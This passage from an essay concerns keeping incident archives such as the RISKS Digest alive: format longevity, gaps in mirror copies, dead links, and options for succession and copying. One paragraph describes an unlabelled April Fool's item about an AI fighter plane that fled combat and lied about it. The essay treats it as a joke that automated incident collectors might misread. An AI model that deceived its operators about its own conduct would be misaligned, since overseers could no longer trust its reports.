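RISKS has lasted so well partly because it is in plain text, so a message from its first issue still opens in any text editor. Neumann knew the danger of other formats. His index includes NASA data from the 1970s that became unreadable when people forgot the file format, and the BBC's Domesday discs, a time capsule that became unreadable within about 15 years.

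Several organisations besides the Newcastle site have copies of the RISKS Digest. SRI keeps its files on an FTP server, an old method of transferring files that Chrome and Firefox stopped supporting in 2021. SecLists has most issues since mid-2001, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has a separate copy built from the e-mails it received as a subscriber.

A copy can have gaps that nobody notices. The SecLists page shows only one message for the second half of 2004 and none for 2005. Rahman and colleagues' study of infrastructure failures found more cases in 2005 than in any other year, but to anyone repeating the study from the SecLists copy, the failures would seem to have stopped by then.

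Links are a separate problem, because saving an issue does not save the articles it cites. In the notice at the end of issue 34.86, the RISKS Digest (2026) said of failed web addresses that "we do not try to update them", and suggested searching for words from the subject line. It also apologised for the damage that e-mail security software does to addresses. Early contributors often typed out or summarised an article, so their items still make sense without the original. Some recent items depend on their links. One in the February issue, about scammers who use AI to target authors, consists of one sentence and a link, so readers will learn almost nothing about the scam if the linked page disappears.

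Issue 34.91 of the RISKS Digest (2026) has a different weakness. Its second item, about an AI fighter plane that fled from combat and then lied about it, is an April Fool's joke that Neumann did not label a spoof, the way he did in his index. The date, the manufacturer's name ("Avril Systèmes") and an expert called "Dr. S. Calvin", after Isaac Asimov's robot psychologist, make the joke fairly clear. Neumann's readers would have recognized it, but a program that collects AI incidents from old text might not. An archive meant to last for decades has to make sense to people, and now to software, that would miss jokes its first readers understood.

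The AIID offers its whole database for download and stores the text of reports as well as their addresses, which protects it from dead links much better than storing addresses alone would. But anyone using a saved copy to keep the database running would still have to host the website, maintain its code and decide what to do with new submissions. Newspapers also own the copyright in their articles, which limits how freely another organisation could republish the text.

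### The choices open to an archive's keeper

The best time to find a successor is while the founder is still working. A deputy could edit every fourth issue, first with the founder's help and then alone, so readers would get used to a different style. Training the deputy would take some of the founder's time at first, and the founder would permanently give up some control. The archive would also become less consistent, since another moderator would have accepted different stories than Neumann did. Researchers could allow for this if each issue named its editor.

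An outsider can sometimes revive an archive after it has stopped. ThreatCluster's *Bugtraq Mailing List Relaunches to Support Cybersecurity Community* (2026) reports that the security researcher Jonathan Brossard relaunched Bugtraq, a list about security flaws that dates from 1993, in August, along with a new list for AI research. It is too early to say whether the relaunch will last. Waiting for someone to revive an archive does no harm at first, but subscribers gradually leave, and each month without an issue adds cases that somebody will have to find later.

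A host institution can turn the moderator's role into a paid job that outlasts whoever holds it. If Neumann's "many hours" came to ten a week, replacing him would cost about a quarter of a full-time salary a year. But the host may want a say in what the archive publishes. A university or professional society would worry about lawsuits, and a body funded by technology companies would be hosting a list of its funders' failures. A written promise of editorial independence would help, but the host could still cut the budget.

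Publishing the data openly is cheaper, and it lets strangers continue the work without permission from a founder who may be ill or dead. But corrections don't reach copies that people have already downloaded, so false accusations against a company or person may remain in those copies. Victims also may not want their names in files that nobody can withdraw. The keeper can reduce both problems by dating every version, publishing a list of changes and leaving out names that serve no purpose.

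Copies at other institutions cost very little to make, and checking them matters more than having many. Suppose each copy has a 2% chance of disappearing in any year (an invented figure). A single copy would have a 45% chance of surviving for 40 years. With three independent copies that nobody checks, the chance that at least one survives is 83%. If somebody checks every year and replaces any that have disappeared, the archive is lost only if all three disappear in the same year, and the chance of that over 40 years is about 0.03%. The check needs to include the contents, or a copy with a missing year, like the one at SecLists, will pass as complete.

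Narrowing the scope reduces the work immediately. Neumann did this with his index when he stopped updating everything except the election cases, which he thought most urgent. Paeth and colleagues mention specialised AI projects, including databases of political deepfakes and of lawsuits over AI. An editor who knows one subject well can label its cases faster and more accurately. But cases outside every specialist's subject go unrecorded, and a group of small archives depends on more founders, any of whom might leave.

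A keeper who cannot do any of this can still close the archive properly by stating the date of the last complete entry, publishing or handing over the backlog, and depositing a checked copy with a library. This might take a few weeks, and it is much easier for the person who built the archive than for grieving colleagues who may not have the passwords.
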